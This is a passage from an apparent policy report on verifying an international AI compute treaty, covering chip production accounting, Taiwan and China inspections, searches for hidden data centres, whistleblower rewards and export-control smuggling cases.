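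The readers would contain chips themselves, so each government might suspect the other of adding a hidden function. According to the forum post *If you can't trust, then verify*, Washington and Moscow never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, even after decades of arms control. The two sides would probably find it easier to agree on very simple counters that both could take apart than on a sophisticated monitoring system.

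#### Protecting the company's secrets

Foundries guard their yields and process settings. A competitor could use the settings to improve its own chips, and a customer who knew the yield could demand a lower price. The company could cover control screens when inspectors are nearby, since they don't need the settings. Under the New START nuclear treaty, soft covers similarly let inspectors count the warheads on a missile without seeing their shape.

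Yield is harder to protect, because anyone who knows the numbers of good and scrapped dies can calculate it. The MIRI draft would make this worse by giving the United States and China all the information that the Coalition Technical Body collects. TSMC's yields would in effect go to the Chinese government, which partly owns TSMC's competitor SMIC, China's largest foundry.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) recommends neutral verifiers and privacy-protecting ways to share data. A neutral body could keep the detailed figures for each fab and tell the two governments only the number of finished chips, their serial numbers and whether the accounts balanced. If the accounts didn't balance, both governments could see the relevant records. The governments would get less information than the draft promises, but TSMC would be much more likely to cooperate.

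#### Separating AI chips from phone chips

Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily tell current AI chips from phone chips, because AI chips have large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. This is probably true of finished chips, but the memory is not yet attached when a wafer leaves the fab, and phone chips also contain circuits for AI calculations. Die size is a better clue at that stage, because a typical phone processor is only about 100 square millimetres.

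A company could avoid this test by dividing an AI processor into several small dies and joining them during packaging. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the design of every product made on an advanced process, or at least take apart a random sample. Ilhan and colleagues suggest checking more important chips more closely. An agency could verify every AI wafer and only spot-check phone wafers, if it counted the masks for both.

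### Older and hidden factories

An agency that monitored only the newest fabs would miss older designs that are still useful. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, used a seven-nanometre process, one generation behind the H100's. It performs 312 trillion operations a second in the FP16 format, a little under a third of the H100's speed, so 51 A100s have about the same capacity as 16 H100s. An agency would have to cover the seven-nanometre plants too, and perhaps some older ones. Sufficiently old chips would use so much space and power for each calculation that a hidden cluster would be easier to find by other means.

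Building a secret fab is a less urgent worry. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today for leading AI chips because a fab is too large and complex to hide. One EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, and ASML knows where it has delivered every one. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to watching for new fabs.

This could change if better algorithms made smaller amounts of compute dangerous, because a violator could then use simpler chips from a smaller factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even then a hidden data centre would be harder to find than the factory that supplied it. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing will not stay this concentrated for long, and that secure mechanisms on chips may take about that long to develop. If so, governments should start tracking chip-making equipment now, while few companies sell it.

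### Limiting or stopping production

Article VI lets the Executive Council limit the number of AI chips the world makes each year. The limit should allow owners to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses, without letting any country stockpile them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes production quotas, combined with a record of who holds each chip.

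A rough limit can be based on how many chips need replacing each year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each lasted five years, owners would need about 4 million replacements a year. At 63 dies per wafer and a 60 percent yield, making them would take about 107,000 wafers a year. The limit should count H100-equivalents rather than chips, because otherwise companies could replace each old chip with a much faster one.

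Accurate accounts matter even more at that scale, because misstating yield by two percentage points across the whole industry would hide about 135,000 dies, enough to complete a forbidden run within hours.

Dividing the quota would probably cause more argument than setting it. The estimate attributes 1.12 million of the chips to China, or about 5.5 percent. If the Council gave each country enough to replace what it already had, China would be agreeing to remain far behind. If it allowed China to catch up, American critics would say the treaty was helping a rival. The draft includes no guidance on how the Council should choose, and either China or the United States could block a decision.

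Inspectors would not need to count wafers if a plant shut down completely. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on new AI chips that rival states could check with satellite images and electricity readings, and they rate verified fab shutdown as technologically ready. That rating is convincing for a plant that closes entirely. Remote checks don't work for a plant that stops making AI chips but continues to make phone chips, because it would look almost the same from outside and use nearly as much power. Inspectors would have to seal the masks for AI chips and keep counting wafers. Closing the whole plant would be easier to verify, but it could also cut off the supply of new phones and computers.

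A halt also needs a rule for unfinished wafers. Processing takes three months, so a fab told to stop today could have thousands of AI wafers partway through production. The simplest rule would be to let the fab finish them under supervision and put the dies in sealed storage. Half-finished wafers are harder to count reliably, and the company would lose less money if it could finish them.

### Taiwan's position

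The most important factories for the treaty are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and most governments do not recognise as a state. Taiwan probably could not join as a member, because China would have to accept it as an equal. But if the treaty treated Taiwan as a non-member, ASML's sales of chip-making equipment to TSMC would face a presumption of denial, and shipments of high-bandwidth memory from South Korea would need special permission. If it treated Taiwan as part of China, Beijing would be responsible for registering TSMC's chips, which Taiwan would not accept.

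Nuclear safeguards offer a way around this. In December 1971, shortly before it recognised the government in Beijing, the IAEA signed a three-way agreement with the United States and the authorities in Taipei. Its inspectors still visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under that agreement. The agency describes its relationship with Taiwan as non-governmental, which has allowed China to tolerate the inspections without treating Taiwan as a state.

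American pressure has been as important as the inspections. In January 1988, Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, fled to the United States with information about secret weapons work. Washington then made Taiwan close its largest research reactor. It could do this because it supplied nuclear fuel and helped to defend the island. It has similar influence over TSMC, which depends on American software, machines and customers.

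A similar agreement for chips could include the United States, Taiwan's authorities and the Coalition Technical Body. Taiwan would pass its own law giving inspectors access. It used domestic law in a similar way in 2009, when it gave legal force to two UN human rights treaties that it could not join. Taiwan would also need to add an exception to its national security law, because that law sets prison terms of up to 12 years for passing protected chip technology to China.

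The main difference from the nuclear arrangement is that China would want to see more. It could leave a few Taiwanese reactors to the IAEA, but it would be much less willing to accept American assurances about the fabs that make most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse to admit Chinese officials to TSMC's fabs. The best compromise is probably a team from countries that both sides accept, which would report the same chip counts to Washington and Beijing at the same time. South Korea and Japan have competing chip companies, so the inspectors might have to come from countries such as Switzerland, Singapore or Brazil.

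### China's own supply chain

China needs different checks, because one government could influence almost every step of production there. SMIC makes processors for Huawei on a seven-nanometre process without EUV machines, by using older equipment to print the finest layers in several passes. Output has been small by TSMC's standards. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese companies have had time to expand since then, so inspectors should not assume the figure still holds. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American hardware controls alone cannot prevent China from developing more advanced AI.

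In the main supply chain, a dishonest packaging plant in Taiwan would need a memory company in South Korea to falsify its records too. In China, officials could tell the foundry, the memory maker and the packaging plant to report matching figures, so comparing their records would prove very little. Low yields would also make cheating easier, because a plant that discards most of its dies has more scrap to hide good ones in.

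Foreign suppliers can still provide some independent evidence. Chinese fabs have bought many of their lithography machines from ASML and much of their supply of light-sensitive chemicals from Japan. Inspectors could use the number of machines to calculate the most wafers a fab could produce, then use deliveries of chemicals and spare parts to estimate how many it did produce. This evidence will become less useful as Chinese companies replace the foreign suppliers.

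The treaty would therefore need permanent foreign inspectors inside China's advanced fabs from the start, with their own wafer counters and access to the scrap. China would reasonably demand the same at Intel's plants and at TSMC's fabs in Arizona. If either country refused, Article VI would require it to stop making AI chips at those sites. China would lose more from a halt if it could not import enough chips to replace its own, so access to TSMC's output might be the best incentive the United States could offer China to admit inspectors.

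## How would an agency find undeclared chips and data centres?

Inspectors at the factory can track new chips, but companies already own about 20 million AI chips, and some owners would not declare theirs. Koopmanschap and Barten say the search for hidden chips would mostly happen once, when the treaty takes effect, provided inspectors keep track of every chip made afterwards. They also expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as smaller amounts of compute become dangerous. Inspectors can monitor a chip they know about in a cluster of any size, but a small hidden cluster leaves few traces.

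### Starting with records

An agency would begin by requiring everyone with a covered cluster to report it. Scher and colleagues suggest adding incentives in appendix D of their draft. The government could buy the chips, or let owners keep them and offer cheap electricity at a monitored site. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repaired them and used them in secret.

The agency would then use sales records to identify who had failed to report. It would collect several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Customs records could reveal imports that bypassed American sellers, although customs categories generally group AI servers with other computers. Each resale makes a chip harder to track, so the law should also require resellers and repair shops to keep records.

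Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI, which has no legal powers, linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They take this as the approximate maximum size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips could also be divided into 62,500 separate clusters of 16.

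Finding out where the chips are is harder. Epoch AI matched 15 percent of them to particular data centres, though it looked only for large ones. It relies mainly on satellite images, permits and company statements, according to its *Methodology*. A national agency should do much better, because it could order Google or Microsoft to list every site.

Smuggled chips are a bigger problem, because the buyer named in the sales record has passed them to someone else. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had sent between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025.

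Bank records could connect buyers who appear unrelated. Someone who wanted 150 H100s could set up ten companies and have each buy 15, staying below the chip limit. The sales records would show ten lawful purchases of about $465,000 each, but bank records might show that all the money came from one account. American banks must already report suspicious transactions, normally within 30 days of noticing them. That might be soon enough, since 150 chips would need about 78 days to reach the MIRI draft's training limit.

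Electricity records can also help, because a data centre draws power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An agency could ask utilities for a list of customers with steady demand. At 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, the list would include paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines, and inspectors could visit all of them within a few weeks. The method stops working at 100 kilowatts, because millions of American businesses could plausibly use that much.

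Electricity records may be more useful for finding chips in houses. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, 16 H100s use as much electricity as 13 average American homes. That would stand out on a residential street but not on an industrial estate. Police have long used electricity bills to look for indoor cannabis farms. An owner with a private generator could avoid this check. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centres to generate their own power could make sites with private generators seem normal.

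### What satellites can see

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. The table shows how this clue disappears as sites get smaller.

| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
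| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a fairly small building is suspicious. A 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling would not look unusual from above.

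#### The test behind the 10-megawatt figure

Koopmanschap and Barten also base the 10-megawatt limit on Joshua Clymer's 2025 program for recognising data centres in satellite images. In the test, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are only weak evidence that the classifier can't find small sites. A classifier that normally found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real detection limit might be 4 megawatts, or about 4,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open-source analysis cannot establish the smallest site anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

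They do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so in a national search a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would give inspectors about 59,000 addresses to check.

The agency also has to know where to point the classifier. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases. Epoch adds that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. Public researchers may therefore miss a site several times larger than the smallest one a satellite image would reveal.

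#### Deliberate concealment

These limits assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. A careful violator could put the chips in an old factory that already had cooling towers and a large power supply. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted it. This would be quick in the United States, which has only a handful of smelters, but a violator could also hide chips in many other kinds of factory.

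A violator could also build underground. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, but someone has to place them near a site already under suspicion, and the operator can dampen the vibrations. Network traffic is also an unreliable clue, because a training cluster exchanges most of its data internally and can run without an outside connection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a violator could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

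### Between 16 and 10,000 chips

Satellites can reliably find only sites that are at least roughly 600 times the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit. A site with 9,000 H100s could fall just below that size and still finish a forbidden run in about 31 hours. To find sites that are over the treaty limit but too small for satellites to detect reliably, an agency would have to rely on records and people.

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be to domestic authorities. Their ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried to find every AI chip in a country.

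| Method | 10,000 H100s or more | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
| Electricity records | Somewhat | – | – | – |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
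| Whistleblowers | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Buying or storing chips | – | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sting operations | – | – | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |

The rating for compulsory reporting at 16 chips seems optimistic, because someone planning a forbidden run won't report it. The low rating for electricity records is reasonable for businesses but seems too pessimistic for small clusters in houses.

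Unlike the researchers whose work Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a national agency could compel people to hand over records. A site with 1,000 H100s might look like a supermarket from above, but it would appear in a server company's accounts, a landlord's lease and a utility's meter readings. Investigators could start with the list of chip buyers, remove everyone whose declaration matched their purchases, and look for steady electricity use at the remaining addresses. They would then have far fewer places to visit.

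This advantage disappears if the government is hiding the site, since it controls the agency. Foreign sales records would still provide some evidence. Scher and colleagues think that even a classified project would probably have bought its chips through a traceable supplier at some point.

#### Interviews, stings and searches

The best people to interview may be those who have worked at many sites, such as electricians, cooling engineers and removal workers. A cooling engineer would probably remember installing four large chillers at an office with six employees. Smaller sites need fewer workers, so the owner might be the only witness at a site with 16 chips.

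To find small clusters, officers could watch repair shops, because someone with undeclared chips will eventually need a part replaced. They could also pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. These stings would work better at home than abroad, where they would violate another country's sovereignty. In the United States, officers would have to target people who were already looking for illegal chips, because courts acquit defendants whom officers persuaded to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit.

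The last step is a search, usually with a warrant, to confirm whether the chips are there. A large data centre is unmistakable from inside. But sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which a person could keep in a cupboard or move in a van, so officers would need to search quickly once they had an address. They would find few clusters this small without an informant.

### Protecting and paying informants

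Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would probably sign the treaty only if many people already feared advanced AI. They suggest that national leaders describe reporting a hidden cluster as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. They also think that even a secret state project would employ enough people for someone to talk.

An informant in the United States would currently take a considerable risk. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI workers had no dedicated protection and had to rely on patchy state laws. A California law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, but it would not protect an electrician who found an undeclared cluster in a warehouse.

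Wilson and colleagues argue that a well-designed law can protect whistleblowers without exposing trade secrets. Federal law already lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. An AI law should add protection against dismissal, cover contractors as well as employees, and cancel any contract term that forbids contacting the agency.

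#### What the SEC's reward programme shows

Some people will come forward only if they are paid. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has run a reward programme since 2011. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the informant can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. These figures show that insiders will provide valuable evidence under such a system, though some might have done so without a reward.

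The SEC also receives many useless tips. In the 2024 financial year it received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and made awards to 47 informants. An AI agency with a few hundred inspectors could not visit every reported address. It should first compare each tip with chip sales and electricity records, and keep its fastest response for tips about large clusters.

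The SEC's payment formula would need changing. Applied to the value of confiscated H100s, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, it would give:

- 100 chips: $310,000 to $930,000
- 20 chips: $62,000 to $186,000

The smaller reward might not persuade an engineer to risk a well-paid career. If the cluster belonged to a foreign government, there might be no money to collect. A fixed minimum reward, paid soon after a search confirmed the tip, would work better. SEC informants often wait years for their money, and that delay matters more when a training run could finish next week than when the offence is an old fraud.

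The law should refuse rewards to anyone who organised an undeclared cluster, or people could buy chips just to report them and collect the reward. But it should offer immunity to junior participants who come forward early, because at a site run by three people, one of them may be the only possible informant.

### Why the search would become harder

The number of chips needed for a dangerous model will probably fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. The plausible range was five to 14 months. After two years, work that now requires 10,000 H100s would therefore require:

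- about 3,000 if the halving time is 14 months
- 1,250 if it is eight months
- about 360 if it is five months

In all three cases, satellites would probably miss a site that they can find today. The estimate used models from 2012 to 2023, so the present rate may be different. The agency's ability to find hidden sites would also depend partly on whether the MIRI draft's ban on AI research worked.

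Better chips have a similar effect because they fit more compute into a site of the same size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one Google data centre has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 megawatts for its computers. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, 10 megawatts would support about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 22,900 in 2028. This would matter less if inspectors tracked all new chips from the factory, because hidden sites would then contain mostly older chips.

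#### Spreading a training run over many sites

A violator could also divide a large training run among many small clusters connected over the internet. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason to track chips rather than buildings. Their example is sites with about 5,000 chips each, but the sites could be much smaller.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original draft's rule on networked chips would be hard to enforce against distributed training, because if inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it was connected to any others. MIRI reviewed research on distributed training and built a simulator to estimate how well larger networks would work. It then proposed requiring owners to also declare any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

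The change matters most for older chips, which have a lot of memory for their speed. Under the original rule, someone could keep about 50 Nvidia A100 chips in one place without declaring them. The new rule would allow only 16 if each had 80 gigabytes of memory. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The violator would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI thinks somebody would almost certainly report them.

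That argument is convincing for frontier-scale models but much less so for the draft's training limit. Seven sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 104 days if they worked together perfectly. If slow connections wasted half their computing power, 14 sites could reach it in the same time, using about $7 million of chips. A group of friends could look after 14 sites without hiring technicians. The agency's best chance of catching them would probably be when they bought the chips.

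Small-scale distributed training already works. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. If a frontier model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, that run would have been about as large as the MIRI draft allows. Training on ordinary phones and computers is a more distant worry, because the same article cites an estimate that one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world.

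#### How much could stay hidden?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for joint American and Chinese control of AI. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain about its estimates.

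Even if 98.5 percent is correct, the remaining 1.5 percent of chips could easily be used to break the MIRI draft's rules. Epoch's figure for China is 1.12 million chips, and 1.5 percent of that is 16,800. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under 17 hours. AI Futures is less worried because it is trying to prevent a much larger hidden project, one that gains a decisive military advantage. It calculates that this would take more than a decade with so few chips.

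AI Futures therefore wants governments to use the agreement to make advanced AI safe within a decade or two, before better chips and algorithms let anyone train a dangerous model on a university's computers. The MIRI draft has no end date, so an agency enforcing it might have to keep searching long after that.

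## How well are chip export controls enforced today?

The United States already polices AI chips, but only their export. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works with other agencies to catch people who send them without one. These controls are the closest evidence of what a national enforcement body could achieve.

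### From a licence to an investigation

The rules identify restricted chips by their performance. Ansari describes two entries on the American control list, 3A090 and 4A090, which cover the chips and the computers that contain them. An exporter has to work out whether its product falls under either entry, then tell BIS who is buying it, who will use it and why. BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments before deciding. A licence may carry conditions, such as a ban on resale. The rules continue to apply after export, so a Malaysian company that bought a chip lawfully would need American permission to send it on to China.

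BIS can check a buyer before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. In an end-use check, an officer visits the stated address, asks to see the goods and compares them with the shipping papers. The officer has no right to enter a foreign company's building, so the visit depends on the host government's cooperation. In China, officials from the Ministry of Commerce arrange the visits and attend them. If a government stalls a check for 60 days, BIS's policy since 2022 has been to put the company on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most controlled American goods. An agency enforcing the MIRI draft would have to act in less than those 120 days.

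BIS has nothing to check for many sales, because a seller needs no licence to sell chips inside the United States or to some other countries. Ansari argues that the controls rely on officials being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but don't provide the means to do either.

An investigation usually starts with a tip, a bank's report or a shipment whose papers look wrong. Several agencies then share the work.

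| Body | Main job |
|---|---|
| BIS | Decides on licences, checks end users, investigates with its own agents and imposes civil penalties |
| Homeland Security Investigations | Investigates smuggling and false customs papers |
| Customs and Border Protection | Inspects and detains shipments |
| FBI | Investigates suspected links to foreign governments |
| Justice Department | Decides whether to bring criminal charges |

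### What BIS has to work with

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to a House committee, Kessler (2026) said BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026. It had 25 enforcement officials overseas. Not all 299 positions are for agents, and the staff cover every product BIS controls, including aircraft parts and machine tools. By comparison, round-the-clock inspection of 500 data centres would take about 5,000 people.

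Kessler told the committee that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for $301 million for enforcement in 2027, which would pay for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. Congress may not provide all of it. For 2026, the administration requested $303 million for all of BIS, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), but BIS received $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

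Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports. Penalty totals give him some support. Kessler said BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than twice the enforcement unit's 2026 budget. But the three civil settlements he highlighted, with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, were not about AI chips. Those are large companies that can pay, while a smuggler with a shell company and a rented warehouse may have little money left to collect. An agency that had to fund itself through fines would therefore have a reason to pursue other cases instead of chip smuggling.

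### Two smuggling cases

#### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, in Texas, is the case that has produced convictions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. The scheme received more than $50 million by wire transfer from China.

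Court papers describe one purchase in more detail. The Wire China reports that a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 circuit boards. The boards were to carry 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, at an average of about $23,200 per chip. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the full order could have completed a training run forbidden by the MIRI draft in about five days. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 boards, or 256 chips.

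Prosecutors have also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who are presumed innocent. Prosecutors allege that Gong's group bought chips through intermediaries who claimed the customers were in the United States or in countries that need no licence. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and described the chips on export forms as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped organise inspections of the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company. After federal authorities detained some equipment, he allegedly discussed a story that would get it released.

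The Justice Department's release does not say what first alerted investigators. It credits BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI, and says the operation seized chips worth more than $50 million. Hsu agreed to cooperate, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. He faces up to ten years in prison.

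Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had by then decided to allow sales of H200s to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Hsu had still broken the law, because he had no licence. But juries and foreign customs services are harder to persuade that a chip is too dangerous to export once the government takes a share of the sales.

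#### The Supermicro-linked charges

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people over a much larger scheme. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Each faces three conspiracy counts, according to CFO Dive: to violate export law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. These are charges and not convictions. Supermicro has said it is cooperating with law enforcement, Fortune (2026) reports.

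Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, workers often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, which sent them on to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. About $510 million of servers allegedly took this route over three weeks in spring 2025. At $31,000 per chip, that would be around 16,000 chips, though the number is probably lower because a server's price includes other parts and some of the chips were newer and more expensive.

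The group allegedly prepared for inspections too. Prosecutors describe fabricated records, staged inspections and thousands of "dummy" servers, according to Converge Digest. If this is true, an inspector who only counted boxes could have signed off on a building with no AI chips in it. An inspector can rule that out only by opening some of the servers, as a treaty inspector should, or by switching them on and running a calculation that a dummy could not do.

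In November 2025 prosecutors also brought a case over chips that allegedly took other routes, through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

### When the seller does the checking

With so few officials overseas, BIS relies heavily on companies to watch their own customers. Testimony by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 made the limits of this public. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he attributed this to a long supply chain in which the offender was "our customers' customers'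 customer".

Most of the questions were about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. Huang had earlier said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports. At the hearing he said that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and that Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

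It is therefore too early to say that Megaspeed diverted any chips. But the investigation has been slow. Huang said he first learned of a government investigation in 2024, and at the end of 2026 officials were still trying to establish where the chips had gone. Nvidia could stop selling to Megaspeed, but it could not force the company to let it in. A seller also loses a customer if its checks uncover a problem. A treaty inspector would need a legal right to enter and a salary that did not depend on sales.

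In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren made the more serious accusation that the Commerce Department had cleared Nvidia's exports and "reportedly muzzled investigators" who were looking into Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She gave no evidence for this in the statement. If it is true, political leaders restrained an enforcer, a problem that a larger BIS budget would not solve.

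### How many chips get through?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on news reports and other partial evidence. Epoch AI's newer estimate is in H100-equivalents and covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

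Operation Gatekeeper seized $50 million of chips, which would be roughly 2,200 chips at the price in Hsu's Lenovo order. The table compares this number with the two estimates.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled to China | Gatekeeper seizures as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security, 2024 only | 140,000 (median) | 1.6 percent |
| Epoch AI, to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 0.1 to 0.8 percent |

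These shares understate total enforcement because they count only one operation. But even if agents had seized five times as many chips, the total would be under 4 percent of Epoch's lowest figure. Enforcement looks much better only if the think tank's lowest figure of 10,000 is right, since 2,200 chips would be about a fifth of that. This seems unlikely, because Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Eight such deals would cover about 34,000 chips, though they may have taken place over more than one year.

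Investigators can also look for smuggled chips in trade records, but these seem to miss most of them. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving along regional smuggling routes. The same investigation linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. That is more than 300 times the amount C4ADS could trace through trade data, though the purchases are not proof of smuggling. Smugglers could produce such a gap by describing AI chips as generic computer parts.

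Enforcement can also succeed without seizing chips, because the threat of arrest may discourage some buyers, and smuggling makes chips more expensive and harder to repair. These effects could be enough for export controls, which are meant to keep China's AI industry behind America's, but they would not be enough for the MIRI draft, because someone could use a single smuggled shipment the size of Hsu's order to break the training limit within a week.

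### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Officials would not have to visit so often if chips could prove where they were. The usual proposal relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be nearby. Shanghai is about 3,800 km away, so the fastest possible reply from there would take:

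- 2 × 3,800 km ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 0.025 seconds, or 25 milliseconds

If the reply arrives in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of the server and cannot be in Shanghai, because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in empty space, so the chip would probably be within 200 km.

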